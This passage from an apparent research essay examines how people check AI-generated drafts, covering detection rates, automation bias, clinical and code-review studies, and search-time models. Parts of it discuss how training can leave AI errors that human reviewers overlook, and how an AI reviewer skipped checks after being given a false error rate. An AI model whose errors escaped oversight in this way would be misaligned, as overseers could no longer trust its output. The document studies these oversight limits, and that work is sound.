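A chip inspector works from a short list of flaws, but an AI draft can be wrong in many ways. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults. Most believed that AI at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes things up, contradicts experts, ignores instructions, and makes typing or grammatical errors. A checker can find only the typing and grammatical errors by scanning the page, because an invented court case, for example, has the same form as a real one.

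Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output, so training may also remove the mistakes that people notice and leave those they overlook. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that do AI safety research, and adds that these systems' errors may not resemble human ones.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. People catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, or 55 per cent overall. If training then removes exactly the errors that people catch, 5 obvious and 40 subtle ones remain. The same people now catch only 28 per cent, although they check as well as before. Fewer errors get past them (about 33 instead of 45), so the training still helps. But a detection rate measured on the old system would far overstate the rate for the new one. This is a prediction rather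 than a finding, and the same paper says that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

Omissions are hard to find because nothing on the page is wrong. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, points out that the checker has to notice what is missing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found six omissions and one invented statement. When physicians wrote notes on the same six patients by hand, they left out the same items 58 per cent of the time, so many of the omissions were probably unimportant.

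### A prevalence that can change

Error rates in AI drafts vary widely. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44 per cent of 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write their consultation notes said they find errors in 10 to 30 per cent of the notes, although half of the doctors considered the errors minor or insignificant. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists reported clinically significant invented statements ("hallucinations") in 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses. Lijo found no errors in 140 short financial briefs written by an AI system, apart from those he had planted. This puts the system's own error rate below about 2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, but only for that system and that kind of brief.

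The error rate can also change during a working day. The general practitioners reported more errors when several people were in the room or the patient had a complex history. A software update can change the rate overnight, and the drafts may look as fluent as before.

In Embrey's experiments, people adjusted to a change in the defect rate only if they got feedback or a warning. Someone who checks AI drafts may get neither, and would then have little chance of noticing that errors had become more common. But the low-prevalence effect may also be weaker without feedback, as it was in Cox's experiment. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback. The tasks were matching unfamiliar faces, spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, and the blood-cell experiments included experts as well as novices.

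### Lookups instead of eye movements

The assumption that the checker can see the error in the item fails most clearly. If a brief gives a company's revenue as $4.2 billion and the true figure is $2.4 billion, the checker can't detect the mistake from the brief alone. She has to open the company's accounts and find the right line. Checking a citation takes even longer, because she has to find the source and read enough of it to judge whether it supports the claim.

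In the random-search model, τ is the length of one fixation divided by its chance of finding the defect. When the defect is a wrong figure, a lookup replaces the fixation and takes minutes instead of a third of a second. Suppose a 200-word brief contains nine figures, one of them wrong, and each lookup takes 3 minutes. Reading the brief takes about 50 seconds and checking all the figures takes 27 minutes, so reading faster saves almost no time. The checker has no reason to look up the same figure twice, so the chance of having found the error should rise in nine equal steps, closer to the straight line of a systematic search than to an exponential curve.

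A checker who never opens a source has a low detection ceiling. If only 30 per cent of the errors contradict something else in the draft, her a is at most 0.3 however long she reads. If she checks the sources, a might be close to 1. The ceiling therefore depends on how she spends her time as well as on her skill.

Lijo measured how error detection changed with the number of lookups allowed, but used an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from American companies' quarterly reports. At each limit on lookups, Lijo tested the reviewer on 25 briefs with one planted error each.

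| Lookups allowed | Errors caught | Steps of equal size | Lijo's fitted exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 11% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 33% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The reviewer did better than chance with one lookup because some errors left clues. When Lijo replaced a figure with another company's, the same number appeared twice in the brief, and the reviewer caught 89 per cent of these errors. It caught 44 to 67 per cent of the other kinds, such as transposed digits or a figure from the wrong period. The exponential curve fitted the results slightly better than a straight line, but 25 briefs per lookup limit are too few to establish which shape is correct.

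Professional work can take a long time to check. Lijo cites GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI systems on professional tasks, in which experts took an average of 109 minutes to review work that would take 404 minutes to produce. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians had up to 3 minutes to edit a summary of a patient's stay and up to 10 minutes to read the hospital record.

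For code, the equivalent of a lookup is a test that would fail if the code were wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI system as it wrote code. They felt confident but missed "silent" defects, which cause no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could expose them. More time for generic checks would probably not have helped much.

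*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) goes further and argues that when an AI agent carries out a series of actions itself, people can't reliably catch its errors by reviewing only what it produces, so someone has to supervise the actions as they happen. This is plausible for irreversible actions but too pessimistic about written drafts, since clinicians catch many of the errors in those.

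### Errors with a common cause

An AI system that misreads a table may repeat the mistake in every report it writes, whereas an inspector usually can't infer anything about one casting from a scratch on another. Suppose each of 100 AI-written reports has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, about five reports will be wrong. If they all come from a single misreading, there is a 95 per cent chance that no reports are wrong and a 5 per cent chance that all of them are.

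An error shared by many AI-written reports can be easier to catch than independent errors. If a checker reads only 10 of 100 reports, she will miss most of a handful of independent errors, but she has ten chances to notice one that appears in all 100 and can then correct it everywhere. If she cannot recognise the shared error, all 100 reports go out wrong. The average detection rate does not show this difference. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a related problem with conclusions that draw on many AI-written results. Even if the uncertainty given for each result is correct, combining the results reduces uncertainty less than it seems to when those uncertainties are correlated.

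Checkers can also make the same mistakes. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) argues that people who all see few positive cases become biased in the same direction, so adding more people doesn't cancel out their errors. Using another AI system as the second checker might not solve this, because it could share the first system's weaknesses.

### Trust in the source

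Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The experimenters chose a rating for each image and presented it as the output of a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to make the system look credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

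| Radiologists | Correct when the AI rating was right | Correct when the AI rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI rating was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so testing radiologists only on such cases would not show who could catch the AI's mistakes. The right ratings may have raised the scores in the first column above what the radiologists would have scored alone, so the table does not show how much harm the wrong ratings did. The images contained the necessary evidence, so more lookups would not have helped. The wrong ratings seem to have changed how the radiologists judged what they saw.

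*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial that gave physicians either sound or erroneous advice from a language model. The newsletter AI-Rx reports figures for what appears to be the same trial. The physicians could choose whether to consult the AI and could reject anything it suggested. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent for accuracy, against 84.9 per cent for those with sound advice. If those scores cover all six cases, and performance on the three sound ones didn't change, accuracy on the other three fell by about 23 percentage points. (The newsletter gives the overall drop as 14 points, which does not match its own averages but may be an adjusted figure.)

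*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than their baseline. It also reports that people defer to the machine more when its answer is harder to verify, so they may be least likely to look something up when doing so would take longest. Asking the AI to explain its answer does not reliably help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

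Trust can also make people spend less time checking. Lijo re-examines an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task that the language model GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without the model averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5 per cent answered correctly. Those with it averaged 30.9 minutes, and 70.6 per cent answered correctly. A third group, also given an overview of how to use the model, averaged 26.2 minutes, and only 60.0 per cent answered correctly. Over-trust would explain this pattern, but Lijo points out that the consultants may have had little at stake. The model may also have misled them in ways that a few more minutes would not have corrected.

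The public seems to be cautious about trusting AI. In Kelley and colleagues' May 2025 survey, 70 per cent of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 11 per cent found its results very trustworthy. About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other online sources. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and preferred advice to check the results.

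These answers are weak evidence that people catch errors. Someone who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully report checking some of the time, and the survey did not measure what errors anyone found. Respondents who thought generative AI very or extremely useful had about 21 times the odds of trusting its results as those who thought it useless. The people who use it most at work may therefore be the least suspicious of it.

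### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

Results are better when clinicians edit a draft they expect to correct. *For the record* reports that clinicians' review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. If these figures are shares of notes, review removed such errors from about seven in eight of the notes that had them. A clinician who dictated a note knows what it should say, so she can check many of the details from memory. In separate simulations, editing an AI-drafted note took an average of 4.5 minutes.

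In the emergency department study, the one invented statement in the AI draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Six physicians each worked from the draft, and all but the least experienced removed the statement. One error is too few to give a detection rate, but this one, unlike the planted errors, arose in the AI system's normal output.

*A large language model for complex cardiology care* also found that cardiologists who supervised an AI system caught most of its hallucinations, and that their assessments contained fewer errors overall. However, the estimate of how often the system hallucinated came from the cardiologists' own reports. Like the aircraft cracks that no inspector found, any invented statement that all the cardiologists believed would be missing from the count, so the share they caught may be lower than reported.

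The results for hospital summaries were less reassuring. AI drafts needed less editing than physicians' drafts, but reviewers thought that even the edited AI versions contained more invented statements, though usually not severe ones. According to the study's discussion, the limits of 3 and 10 minutes may have been too tight. No second group had longer, so it is unclear how many of the invented statements a slower check would have removed. None of these studies compared the same clinicians at several speeds, so they do not provide a speed-accuracy curve.

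### A company that doubled its output of code

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the program. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

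| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests as before, and by the end the company labelled about 90 per cent of all pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so there were twice as many pull requests per reviewer. But people reviewed a smaller share of the code, so each reviewer looked at only about 1.6 times as many pull requests as before. These were also longer, so the lines per reviewer may have nearly tripled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month,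 while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

In a study by He and colleagues, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging. Much of that may have been waiting, as they did not measure how long people spent reading.

The share of pull requests that were merged stayed roughly flat, but this is weak evidence of quality because lenient reviewers merge defective changes too. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. That doesn't show that reviewers caught the same share of defects as before, though it looks more reassuring than the merge rate.

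Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, so reverts, like the error reports in the Houston pharmacy, leave out errors that nobody noticed. Developers can also fix a defect without reverting the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old or new defects. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against a large increase in new defects.

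Even a perfect record of escaped defects would not show whether reviewers were missing a larger share of them. If better AI tools halved the prevalence of defects while hurried reviewers missed twice the share, the escape rate would not change. The automated reviews may also have caught some of the defects that people used to catch. He and colleagues claim only that quality did not drop suddenly, and accept that their measures miss defects and maintenance problems.

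Human review seems to have fallen because reviewers had less time for all code, not because they especially trusted AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as others to get a human review, and drew about 9 per cent more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) also cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code.

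Studies of public code repositories are harder to interpret. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 per cent of pull requests without signs of AI use got a formal review from someone other than the author, and the rate was typically 8 points lower for those with such signs. But the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests co-written by a person and an AI in open-source projects received no explicit review before they were closed. Co-written submissions from people who did not own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for code written without AI.

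### Over-trust in the exponential model

Lijo applies the exponential curve to AI drafts and asks what happens when a checker believes that errors are rarer than they are. The best time per item, t* = τ ln(qC/wτ), depends on the prevalence q. A checker who thinks that the prevalence is only q/m will choose

t = τ ln(qC/mwτ)

miss rate = m × wτ/qC

She saves τ ln m of checking time on every item and lets through m times as many errors. The total cost per item, including her time and the missed errors, is wτ(m − 1 − ln m) higher than it should be.

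A checker who has to guess a source's error rate should guess high. For the inspector who costs $0.01 a second and has a τ of 10 seconds, underestimating the error rate tenfold saves 23 seconds per item but raises the total cost by 67 cents. Overestimating it tenfold adds 23 seconds but raises the total cost by only 14 cents, because fewer errors get through.

The rule that escapes rise m-fold holds only while the trusting checker still checks something. In the same example, with a prevalence of 2 per cent, she stops checking once m reaches 20, and any further trust lets no more errors through. The rule also assumes that she would eventually find every error. If the detection ceiling is 0.9, tenfold over-trust raises the escape rate only fourfold, from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent, because she would have missed some of the errors anyway.

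Lijo then tested the idea on his AI reviewer. He gave it the same 40 briefs under different instructions. Twelve of them (30 per cent) had a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked thoroughly and let no wrong figures through. When he told it the rate was 3 per cent, it made about seven fewer lookups per brief and made none in 29 of the 40 reviews. It let nine wrong figures through, so 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with an error. Based on the times given in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused an average loss of 135 minutes per brief.

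Wrong figures got through only because the reviewer skipped lookups. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure. The radiologists, by contrast, accepted wrong ratings even though they could see the evidence. Warning the reviewer did not help much. When Lijo told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, seven wrong figures still got through. In 26 of those 40 reviews, it described the 3 per cent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

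The experiment supports the prediction that over-trust makes checking faster and worse, but it does not confirm the m-fold rule, because the well-informed reviewer missed no errors and a tenfold increase on zero is still zero. Skipping a full check was reasonable, since the check would have taken 27 minutes and, at an error rate of 3 per cent, saved only 18 minutes on average. The misinformed reviewer mostly reasoned sensibly from a false error rate, whereas people with automation bias may over-trust a machine even when they know its true error rate. Lijo says that his results are not direct evidence about people.

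### How far the inspection findings carry over

The best reason to expect inspection findings to apply to AI output is that its checkers also have limited time. A checker with 9 minutes can do only three 3-minute lookups, however well she knows the subject. In a survey by Lee and colleagues, cited by Kelley and colleagues, knowledge workers said that lack of time limited how critically they could think. Early quitting doesn't depend on eye movements, so it could also occur when people check text. Someone who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred drafts has the same reason to stop looking sooner as an inspector who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred castings.

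The numbers are much less likely to carry over. An employer can't use a τ measured in seconds on chips to work out how many minutes it takes to check a legal brief. The curve for AI output is probably flat while the checker reads the draft, then rises in steps as she looks things up. Her ceiling depends on whether she has access to the sources, and her effort and judgement depend on how much she trusts the system. That trust can grow with every correct draft she sees, so her curve could change even if her skill and the task stayed the same.

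An inspector has to look at a casting to do the job at all, but someone can approve a well-written draft after a quick read and feel that she has checked it. Two people who each spend ten minutes on a draft may therefore differ greatly in what they catch if one rereads it and the other looks up three of its claims.

Unlike most factories, a company that uses AI can redesign the item to make it easier to check. If each of the nine figures in the brief had a link to its line in the accounts, and a lookup took 30 seconds instead of 3 minutes, a complete check would take under 5 minutes instead of 27. Under Lijo's model, fewer errors should then escape, as with better lighting in a factory, but he did not test this prediction. The prediction also assumes that people would follow the links and that the links would lead to the right line.

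## Estimating the throughput at which a checker misses most errors

A checker misses most errors when her detection probability is below 50 per cent. If the curve P(t) = a(1 − e^(−t/τ)) describes her work, setting P(t) to 0.5 and solving for t gives the time per item at which she finds exactly half of them:

t₅₀ = −τ ln(1 − 0.5/a)

She also needs some handling time for each item, h, to open it and record the result. With both times in minutes, the throughput at the threshold is

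items per hour = 60/(t₅₀ + h)

The table shows the results for a τ of 5 minutes. The values are illustrative and do not describe any real job.

| Detection ceiling, a | t₅₀ | Documents per hour, no handling time | Documents per hour, 1.5 minutes of handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 min | 17 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 4.9 min | 12 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 9.0 min | 7 | 6 |
| 0.5 or lower | – | none | none |

A checker whose ceiling is 0.5 or lower will not catch more than half of the errors, however slowly they work. Someone who checks AI-written briefs without opening the sources could easily be in this position.

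Few employers should aim to find only 50 per cent of errors. If there is no ceiling on the share of errors a checker can find, and τ is the same, finding 90 per cent takes 11.5 minutes per document, or about 5 documents an hour.

### How far the answer can move

Without handling time, a threefold error in τ changes the throughput threefold. If τ is 15 minutes instead of 5, the checker can handle about 6 documents an hour before missing most errors, instead of 17. If it is 1.7 minutes, she can handle 52. An error in the ceiling, a, matters less when a is high. Lowering a from 1 to 0.9 reduces the throughput from 17 to 15, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.51 more than halves the throughput.

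Handling time can take up much of a short check. Cytotechnologists examine Pap smears under a microscope for signs of cervical cancer. American rules limit them to 100 slides in eight hours when they work without a computer, according to *Informatics applied to cytology*. Regulators approved up to 200 slides a day for those using an imaging system that picks out 22 fields of view on each slide.

A cytotechnologist who screens 200 slides a day has 144 seconds for each. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*, calculates that placing the slide and using the computer records take 91 seconds. That leaves 53 seconds for looking, or 2.4 seconds per field. At 100 slides a day, it leaves 197 seconds, so halving the throughput almost quadruples the search time. If τ were two minutes, detection would rise from 36 to 81 per cent.

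### Easy and hard errors together

Suppose half of the errors have a τ of 1 minute and half a τ of 20 minutes, with no ceiling on either. The checker finds 50 per cent of all errors at about 2.2 minutes per document, or 27 documents an hour. At that speed she finds nearly 90 per cent of the easy errors and about 11 per cent of the hard ones.

This is a poor speed if the hard errors cause most of the harm. If a missed easy error costs $10 and a missed hard one costs $1,000, she finds half of the errors but prevents only 11 per cent of the loss. Preventing half of the loss takes almost 14 minutes per document, so she can check only 4 an hour.

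An employer who measured detection only at 2.2 minutes would also overestimate the benefit of slowing down. A single curve through that point has a τ of 3.2 minutes and predicts 95 per cent detection at 10 minutes, but the true figure would be 70 per cent because the checker would still miss most of the hard errors. It is safer to estimate t₅₀ separately for each type of error and set the speed by the type that costs the employer most.

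### Why self-paced checkers may need more time

The formula assumes that the checker searches for the whole of t₅₀. If she has 3.5 minutes for each document but usually stops after 60 per cent of that time, she finds 34 per cent of the errors instead of 50. To find half of them she would need an allowance of 5.8 minutes, or about 10 documents an hour instead of 17. The calculated throughput is therefore best treated as an upper limit for self-paced work. (A checker who can tell which documents are hard, and gives them the time she saves on easy ones, may do somewhat better.)

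Hurrying can also change how much evidence a checker wants before she reports an error. In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day Using the ThinPrep Imaging*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested three cytotechnologists in their own laboratory. The three examined 9,667 slides with the imaging system and did no other work. They worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, each had a target about 15 per cent above that faster speed.

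| Speed | Minutes per slide | Slides reported as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 5.0 | 10.4% |
| As fast as felt safe | 4.3 | 9.2% |
| Higher target | 3.7 | 8.6% |

The percentages come from adding up the three people's counts. The paper gives a combined figure of 8.3 per cent for the last phase, which doesn't match those counts.

In interviews afterwards, the cytotechnologists said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide. Laboratory results support this. Among slides they called atypical, the share that tested positive for high-risk papillomavirus rose from 48 to 59 per cent, as one would expect if they were passing the less obvious cases as normal. They had both shortened their search and raised their criterion. They also said they couldn't keep up the faster speeds routinely, although nobody had imposed a quota.

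The experiment covered nearly 10,000 slides, which was not enough to estimate the threshold to within a factor of three. The true number of abnormal slides is unknown, but if their share was the same at each speed, the ratio between two reporting rates depends only on τ and the times. Comparing the usual speed with the fastest gives a τ of about 5 minutes using the individual counts, or about 8 minutes using the published 8.3 per cent. Allowing for chance, τ could be anything from just over a minute upwards.

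Elsheikh describes a similar experiment by Levi and colleagues, in which three cytotechnologists used a different imaging system. Their time per slide fell by 33 per cent and their abnormal findings by 32 per cent. On the random-search curve, detections can fall at most in proportion to time, so these results suggest an even longer τ, or another change of criterion.

### Measuring the curve for a real job

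*Optimum speed of visual inspection using a systematic search strategy* describes the data needed for a search model as easy to measure. That may be true for a factory part with a few standard defects, but for documents, an employer would need to plant known errors of each important type and have the same people check comparable documents at several fixed speeds.

The planted errors should include missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system found 71 errors, and the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may miss different kinds of errors, but a test without omissions could not show whether they miss omissions too.

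Two speeds are enough to calculate a and τ, and a third tests whether the curve fits. Suppose checkers find 45 per cent of the errors at 3 minutes per document and 65 per cent at 6 minutes. Because the second time is double the first, the ratio of the two rates is 1 + e^(−t/τ), where t is the shorter time. This gives a τ of 3.7 minutes and an a of 0.81. The threshold is then 3.6 minutes, or about 17 documents an hour without handling time. The same curve predicts 78 per cent at 12 minutes. If the checkers find 90 per cent, the errors are probably a mixture of easy and hard ones. An intercept, t₀, adds another unknown, so estimating it as well requires at least three speeds.

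Each checker should work at every speed, because skill varies too much to compare one group working fast with another working slowly. The order of speeds should differ between checkers, and nobody should see the same planted error twice. Renshaw and Elsheikh (2011), in *Predicting screening sensitivity from workload in gynecologic cytology*, reviewed attempts to predict detection from workload. For cytotechnologists without an imaging system, detection began to fall at only 30 slides a day, but the models probably have a high variance because individuals differ so widely. An employer should therefore look at each checker's results as well as the average.

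The test should last as long as a real shift, with the usual breaks. The trials behind the limit of 200 slides were shorter. One cytotechnologist screened for an average of 4.2 hours a day, and the manufacturer scaled up her output to 230 slides in eight hours. European rules let airport screeners look at X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-month study of whether screeners could go on for longer. CASRA (2023), a research group on security screening, concludes that 30 to 40 minutes seems feasible if screeners can stop when their concentration fades.

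### How many planted errors

If the true detection rate is near 50 per cent, 96 planted errors are enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, 19 times out of 20 (1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5/0.1² = 96). At a prevalence of 1 per cent, collecting 96 natural errors would take about 9,600 documents, and somebody would still have to find all the errors the checkers missed.

Testing one type of error at one speed takes 96 planted errors, so testing two types at three speeds takes 576. If 5 per cent of the documents contain a planted error, the test needs 11,520 documents. At speeds of 2, 4 and 8 minutes per document, five checkers would each need about four and a half weeks. Most of this is work they would have done anyway, but the documents they check at the fastest speed may need another check before anyone uses them.

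Even then, the estimate of throughput is rough. Suppose checkers find half of the errors at 3.5 minutes per document and would find all of them given enough time. If the true detection rate at that speed could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the throughput above which they miss most errors could be anywhere from 13 to 23 documents an hour. Narrowing the margin of error on the detection rate from 10 percentage points to 5 would take 384 errors per condition.

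The employer also has to count false alarms at each speed, in case time pressure changes the checkers' criterion.

### What planting errors changes

Planting errors makes them more common, which tends to lower the miss rate. If 1 per cent of documents contain a natural error and the employer plants errors in another 4 per cent, about 5 per cent of the documents contain an error. Airports deliberately use this effect in threat image projection, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. If an employer measures detection this way and then stops planting errors, the detection rate may fall.

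Planting errors in only 1 per cent of documents would reduce this problem, but planting 96 errors would again take 9,600 documents. A compromise is to measure the curve with frequent planted errors and repeat the test at one speed with rare ones, to see how much detection drops.

Artificial errors may also be easier to find than real ones. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used an AI system to insert contradictions into scientific papers. People who rated 50 of these contradictions judged that 34 per cent did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. A checker could notice the poor fit without understanding the contradiction.

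An artificial error can also look natural and still be a poor substitute for a real one. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), judges took 84 per cent of AI-written faulty programs for the work of real students, and rated the artificial mistakes as more plausible than the real ones. But the AI mostly produced clean, textbook mistakes, while 28 per cent of the students' programs had faults that fitted none of the main categories. Errors that people found in earlier work are a better source, though they leave out the errors that everyone missed.

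A planted error can also create unintended errors elsewhere in a document. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), researchers put errors into 42 written chains of AI reasoning and checked by hand that each contained only the intended error. Without that precaution, a checker might correctly report a contradiction that the scorer counts as a false alarm.

### Estimating misses from two checkers

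Capture-recapture, a method that comes from counting wild animals, estimates detection probability from the overlap between two independent searches, without planting errors. Suppose one checker finds 30 errors in a batch and another finds 24, with 18 errors found by both. The first checker found 18 of the second's 24, so her detection probability is about 75 per cent, and the batch contained about 30/0.75 = 40 errors.

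Capture-recapture overestimates checkers' detection rates when both checkers tend to miss the same errors. In the Danish breast-screening study, it would put the number of cancers at 448 instead of 578, and the first reader's detection probability at 85 per cent instead of 66, though some of the 578 may have been invisible at the time.

If the checkers look for different things, the bias goes the other way and the estimated total is too high. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of scientific papers commented on largely different paragraphs. If the two checkers in the example had only 4 errors in common, the estimated total would be 180 and the first checker's detection probability 17 per cent. If they had none in common, as often happened in the Lucent code inspections, the total could not be estimated.

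In Elsheikh and colleagues' cytology experiment, other staff re-examined every slide and found 11 abnormal slides that had been missed in the usual-speed phase and 21 in the fastest. An earlier study had estimated that a second screening catches only about 30 per cent of missed cases, so the true numbers missed may have been about 37 and 70. The cytotechnologists would then have detected about 89 per cent of abnormal slides at their usual speed and 80 per cent at the fastest. These rates give a τ of only 2 to 3 minutes, about half the estimate from the abnormal findings. They also put the 50 per cent threshold far outside the range of speeds tested.

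An employer could combine the two methods by having two people check documents with planted errors, then using capture-recapture to estimate the number of errors. Comparing the estimate with the true number would show how much the two checkers tend to miss the same errors, at least for errors of the kind planted.

### Sampling

An employer who wants more output without cutting t₅₀ could have the checker examine only a sample. If the checker spends 3.5 minutes on one document in five, 87 documents an hour can pass instead of 17, but at a detection rate of 50 per cent she catches only 10 per cent of all errors. On the random-search curve, spending a fifth of that time on every document would catch 13 per cent. Sampling catches more only when each document needs some handling or reading before the search can begin.

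Sampling is more useful for deciding whether a source needs checking at all. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule to AI drafts. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below q, a checker needs about 3/q drafts in a row without an error, or about 300 for a rate of 1 per cent. The rule assumes that she finds every error. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* points out that factories usually rely on a human inspector, who also makes mistakes, to judge the sample. If the checker finds only half of the errors, 300 apparently clean drafts show only that the rate is below about 2 per cent. A new version of the AI system would also require a new sample.

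### Reviewing only doubtful output

Another option is to check only the output most likely to be wrong. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting fund terms and reconciling accounts. In the plain version the AI only did the task, while in another version it also had to cite a passage for each answer and state its confidence, so that a reviewer could start with the answers the AI was least confident in. Ahuja used half of the cases to choose a confidence cut-off and the other half to test it, with a limit of 1 per cent on remaining errors.

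| Version | Share a person must review | Stayed within the error limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 20 of 20 |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 |
| Also rechecks its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 |

If the 49 per cent applied to whole documents, a checker who spends 3.5 minutes on each document she reviews could let through 35 an hour instead of 17. Choosing the cut-off with hindsight would have lowered the share to 40 per cent, so an employer should ask how a supplier calculated such a figure. Ahuja describes the self-checking version as the only one that broke the limit, but it broke it in just one more configuration than the version with citations and confidence.

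These figures also depend on the reviewer catching every error. About 4 per cent of the plain version's answers were wrong, yet it always met the limit because Ahuja counted every reviewed answer as corrected. Suppose that 5 per cent of answers are wrong, that a fifth of those are never reviewed, and that the reviewer catches half of the rest. Then 3 per cent of all answers go out wrong. The reviewer may do a little better than usual, since about 8 per cent of the answers she sees are wrong, instead of 5.

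This works only if stated confidence helps distinguish correct statements from wrong ones. For summaries it barely did, since the AI gave a correct statement higher confidence than a wrong one only 52 per cent of the time. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much review a system needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test in which two systems differed in accuracy by 0.3 percentage points, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's output and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

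An AI system can also flag particular errors in other people's work. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this with applications for American food aid. He assumed that an ordinary check of one part of an application takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, while checking a flag takes 5 minutes and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of flags are correct, as he also assumed, a reviewer checking flags would fix nearly eight errors an hour.

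Choosing cases by statistical risk alone cost about seven times as much as combining risk scores with flags. But the times and success rates are assumptions, and the AI can't flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned. The simulated reviewers also did not search flagged cases for other errors. Real reviewers might well do the same and miss any errors the AI missed.

### Output that is easier to check

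Lowering τ raises throughput without leaving more errors undetected. If better links to sources cut τ from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold rises from 17 documents an hour to 35. If each document also takes 1.5 minutes of handling, the threshold rises only from 12 to 19. Some links may also be wrong. In Ahuja's tests of the version with citations, about 7 per cent of the cited passages were not in the source.

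For years, cytology laboratories have made slides easier to check by using imaging systems that find suspicious cells. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* describes a newer system that collects selected cells in a gallery. Both kinds of system reduce searching, but the cytotechnologist still has to judge the cells. According to Elsheikh, most of the abnormal slides that cytotechnologists missed had abnormal cells in at least one of the fields an imaging system had shown them.

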